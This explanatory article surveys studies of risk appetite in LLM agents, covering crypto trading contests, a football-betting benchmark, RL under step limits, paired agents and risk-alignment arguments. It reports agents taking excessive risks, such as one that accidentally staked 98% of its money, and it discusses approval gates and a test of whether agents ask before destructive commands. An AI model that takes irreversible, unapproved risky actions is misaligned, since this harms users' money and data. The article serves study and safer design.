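A trading agent decides how much to stake, and an agent that runs a shop makes a similar decision when it orders stock. An agent that edits a database or writes code rarely bets money, and its main risks are taking irreversible steps and repeating actions that keep failing.

| Decision at work | Closest feature of a task | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
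| Size of a trade or stock order | Stake in the Cambridge task | Several trades can lose at once for the same reason |
| Deleting data without a backup | One more pump in the balloon task | A burst costs one balloon's points, while lost data can end the whole project |
| Trying again after a failure | Betting again after a loss | A failed attempt at a bug fix often contains information that improves the next one |
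| Stopping to ask a person | Stopping in the balloon or Columbia task | Stopping in a game banks the points, while asking takes up someone's time and leaves the job unfinished |

A working agent also rarely sees the odds of its actions. If it runs 50 commands, each with an undisclosed 2% chance of destroying data, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64%.

An agent at work can also lose the user's money through a bad trade, whereas a player in the games loses its own points. Some models choose more cautiously for a human than for themselves, so these games may make them look bolder than they would be at work.

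### Trading with real money

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest from October 2025 in which six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, each used $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and its account details, then decided whether to open, hold or close a position. It also set its leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the cash behind it.

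To judge how risky a trade is, a researcher needs to know the leverage, the share of the account at stake and the exit plan. In one trade, for example, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 with 20x leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account, but Claude also set an order to sell if the price fell by about 1.5%. If that order had worked as planned, the loss would have been about $1,030, or 10% of the account. The price rose, and the position closed at a profit after almost 16 hours.

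Nof1 found that the models differed in risk appetite, but also that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt affected their behaviour. It warns against ranking models on a single run. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, GPT-5 finished with $4,126 and Grok with $4,208. Those balances don't show whether the models took too much risk or predicted prices badly.

Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, is more informative about risk. An account that rises from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports this figure alongside the volatility of daily returns. In *StockBench* (2025), every model had a smaller drawdown over four months than the 15.2% from buying shares and holding them. The best agents' drawdowns were about 11% to 14%. An agent could get a drawdown of about 11% by keeping a quarter of its money in cash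 and the rest in the same shares, so a small drawdown is better evidence of caution than of skill.

General ability is a poor guide to trading results. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with top scores on a popular general ranking did not trade best. It also found that models differed in risk appetite and in how they divided their money.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The most detailed evidence comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded two trading systems built by their own laboratory. In the first, 3,505 agents traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In the second, between June and August 2026, users created more than 500 agents, most of which traded $10,000 of pretend money at live prices.

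The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second system into six groups by how much the market had moved in the previous 24 hours. The table compares the calmest and wildest groups. In a liquidation, the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up the cash behind it.

| | Calmest markets | Wildest markets |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price movement | 0.31% | 1.75% |
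| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

If hourly movements are independent, these figures imply typical daily movements of about 1.5% in the calmest markets and 8.6% in the most volatile. With leverage of 5, the cash behind a position would typically gain or lose about 8% in a day in the calmest markets and 43% in the most volatile.

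This resembles the Cambridge task, where most models hardly changed their bets as the odds changed. But the trading agents may have been following their users' settings. They used more leverage when users chose a higher setting on a five-point risk slider, and they closely followed any leverage that users named in their written instructions. Nearly all the active agents ran the same Qwen model, so differences between them probably came mainly from these settings.

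Liquidations also depended heavily on the settings. Of the 205 liquidations, 62% came from agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency, although these agents held only about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. With real money, liquidations would come sooner, because the simulated exchange let losses grow about twice as large as the real one would.

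### Staking rules that agents write but don't use

KellyBench, a football-betting environment, shows how an agent can take a huge risk by accident. Grady and colleagues ran five models through a season five times each. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% of the starting balance for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money left.

In seven runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly's rule but never used it to place a bet. One Kimi agent wrote a correct version of the rule, repeatedly misformatted its requests, and then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. A score based only on bet size would count this mistake as extreme boldness.

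Some agents cut their stakes after losing. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent lowered its stakes from 25% to 15% of the amount given by Kelly's rule. A GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season, because the rules required at least one bet each matchday. This is the opposite of loss chasing, and it was sensible because the agent's losses were evidence that its forecasts were worse than the bookmakers' odds. Under Kelly's rule, the stake is zero when the bettor has no advantage.

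### Keeping a trading style after losses

An agent can also respond to losses by changing its strategy. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in five American stocks over all of 2024 with four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. For each model, 32 agents traded based on either price patterns or companies' financial accounts, and decided every ten trading days whether to switch style.

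Half the agents had a prompt describing them as loss-averse, which the researchers expected to make them keep their current style after a loss. The researchers scored each agent by how much its returns had worsened in the periods when it kept its style. When they paired each loss-averse agent with each of the others, the loss-averse agent scored higher in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. When they gave GPT-4o-mini agents no such prompts and split them into groups at random, the figure was 52%, close to chance.

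The result shows that agents can follow a described character over a simulated year, but not that they keep using failing strategies on their own. The score also counts a drop in gains from 5% to 3% as a loss. Keeping a style isn't necessarily riskier than switching, so the study is weak evidence about risk appetite.

### Agents with few steps to work with

Training can make an agent better at recovering from mistakes without making it more careful at each step. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models by rewarding them for finishing tasks that take many steps, then varied how many steps the models could take. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B solved a task at least once in eight attempts, before and after a common form of this training.

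| Task | Quarter of the steps: before | After | All the steps: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 34% | 32% | 59% | 78% |
| Writing code | 43% | 32% | 57% | 67% |
| Using software tools | 5% | 4% | 38% | 45% |
| Querying a database | 30% | 27% | 41% | 49% |

Training improved results on every task when the model could use all the steps. When it had only a quarter of them, training made results slightly worse on three tasks and much worse on coding, even though the prompt included the number of steps remaining.

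Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B suggest why. In the same situation, the trained model chose a better next step than the untrained one only 43% of the time on the frozen lake and 47% of the time in coding. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before that step, these figures rose to 66% and 67%.

This matters most when a mistake can't be undone. An agent can rerun a failed code test, but it may have no way to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. The study shows that an agent's success rate when it has plenty of time can hide poor individual decisions. A worse step isn't necessarily a bolder one, so the study doesn't measure risk appetite.

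Zhu and colleagues improved results by varying the step limit during training. Qwen3-8B's coding success rose from 32% to 46% when it had a quarter of the steps, and didn't fall when it had all of them. Developers who can't retrain a model can at least test it with the step limit it will have in use.

### When two agents choose together

Pairing a bold agent with a cautious one does not guarantee a level of risk halfway between them. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents running Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose one of nine numbered locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but a greater chance of being caught by a predator, and players had to learn that chance from experience.

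Each agent's prompt made it risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking. The agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the partnered rounds, the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices.

| Pair | Average of the two types when alone | Where the pair went |
|---|---|---|
| Averse and neutral | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Neutral and risk-seeking | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Averse and risk-seeking | 5.1 | 5.9 |

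When paired, both agents and people moved towards their partner's appetite for risk. The cautious agent moved further than the bold one, whereas among people the bolder partner moved further. The agents' shift towards risk raised their scores in this game. Risk-averse agents earned about 8 points a round alone, while agents in pairs with one risk-averse and one risk-seeking member each earned about 16. But predators caught those pairs in 42% of rounds, compared with 15% for risk-averse agents alone.

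People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no clear sign of doing so. A developer who adds a cautious agent to restrain a bold one should therefore check that the cautious agent doesn't become bolder itself. However, the study used one model with assigned characters, and the game automatically averaged the two choices. A reviewing agent that could reject its partner's choices might restrain it much better.

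### Whose attitude to risk should an agent have?

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that an agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of getting a table at a popular restaurant, which they both like more than twice as much as a mediocre one. One takes the chance, while the other books the mediocre restaurant to be safe. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both.

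An agent can be a proxy or an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, which suits an assistant that writes emails in the user's name. The developer sets an off-the-shelf tool's attitude to risk, and users choose from a menu of tools, much as they choose investment funds. In one menu of investments, a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a worst loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have reached about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44%.

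Copying a user's short-term caution can work against the user's long-term goals. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept 100, which lowers the chance of an overall loss from 50% to about 7%. An agent that makes many small, independent decisions may therefore serve a cautious user best by taking more risk in each one. This argument fails if the decisions can all go wrong together or if one loss can end the series.

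An agent also shouldn't copy a reckless user if other people could be hurt. A self-driving car shouldn't drive 30 miles an hour over the limit because its owner would. The agent can't pay for the damage or be held properly accountable, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that company policy didn't allow, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

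If the user's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a driver who discovers broken seat belts before picking up a carpool. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without seat belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can also harm someone, and that treating losses as worse already assumes an aversion to risk.

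That objection is reasonable for a user's savings, where too much caution can leave the user poorer in retirement. It is weaker for losses that nobody can reverse or that fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A cautious default makes the most sense for those losses, and in other cases an agent can often ask the user how much risk to take.

### Firm limits or a measured appetite?

A limit in the software works whether an agent takes a large risk by choice, through misjudgment or by accident. A cap on stakes would have blocked Kimi's accidental bet, while testing its risk appetite would probably not have revealed the problem.

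Barton and colleagues provide the best evidence for a fixed stopping rule. They calculated what would have happened to the 6,400 positions if each had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. The rule limits losses, but even the best of 16 exit rules would have left the average position with a small loss.

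Asking an agent to think about the danger was less useful. Agents stated how far they were from liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, but their positions were the same size whether or not they did this. Exchanges liquidated 5.8% of the positions opened with such a statement and 1.2% of those opened without one. The statement probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents may have made it more often when they were already planning something risky, but it clearly didn't prevent them.

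Limits can fail too:

- **Caps on single bets don't limit the total loss.** In the slot-machine experiments, Llama 3.1 8B usually went bankrupt despite a cap on each bet, because it could keep betting. A developer also needs to cap the loss for the whole account.
- **The software may not enforce the limit.** In one 48-hour period, a technical error left 24 of 35 new trading positions without their automatic exit orders. The system should refuse to open a position if it can't protect it. In the same system, written instructions also often overrode the user's setting for trading frequency.
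- **A tight limit on attempts can prevent recovery.** The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained needed extra steps to correct their mistakes. It makes sense to allow many attempts in a test copy of a database and very few in the live one.
- **People stop paying attention.** In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. She had completed the route more than 70 times, and the car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. A person who approves an agent's actions needs enough time and information to refuse, and few enough requests to read each one.

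Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would keep the number of requests low, but someone has to identify those steps in advance. An agent's own caution matters most when it meets a danger that nobody identified. No study has yet shown that a gambling score predicts this caution, so a developer should test for it directly. The test would give the agent a copy of the real system, including a destructive command that needs no approval, and count how often the agent asks before running that command.
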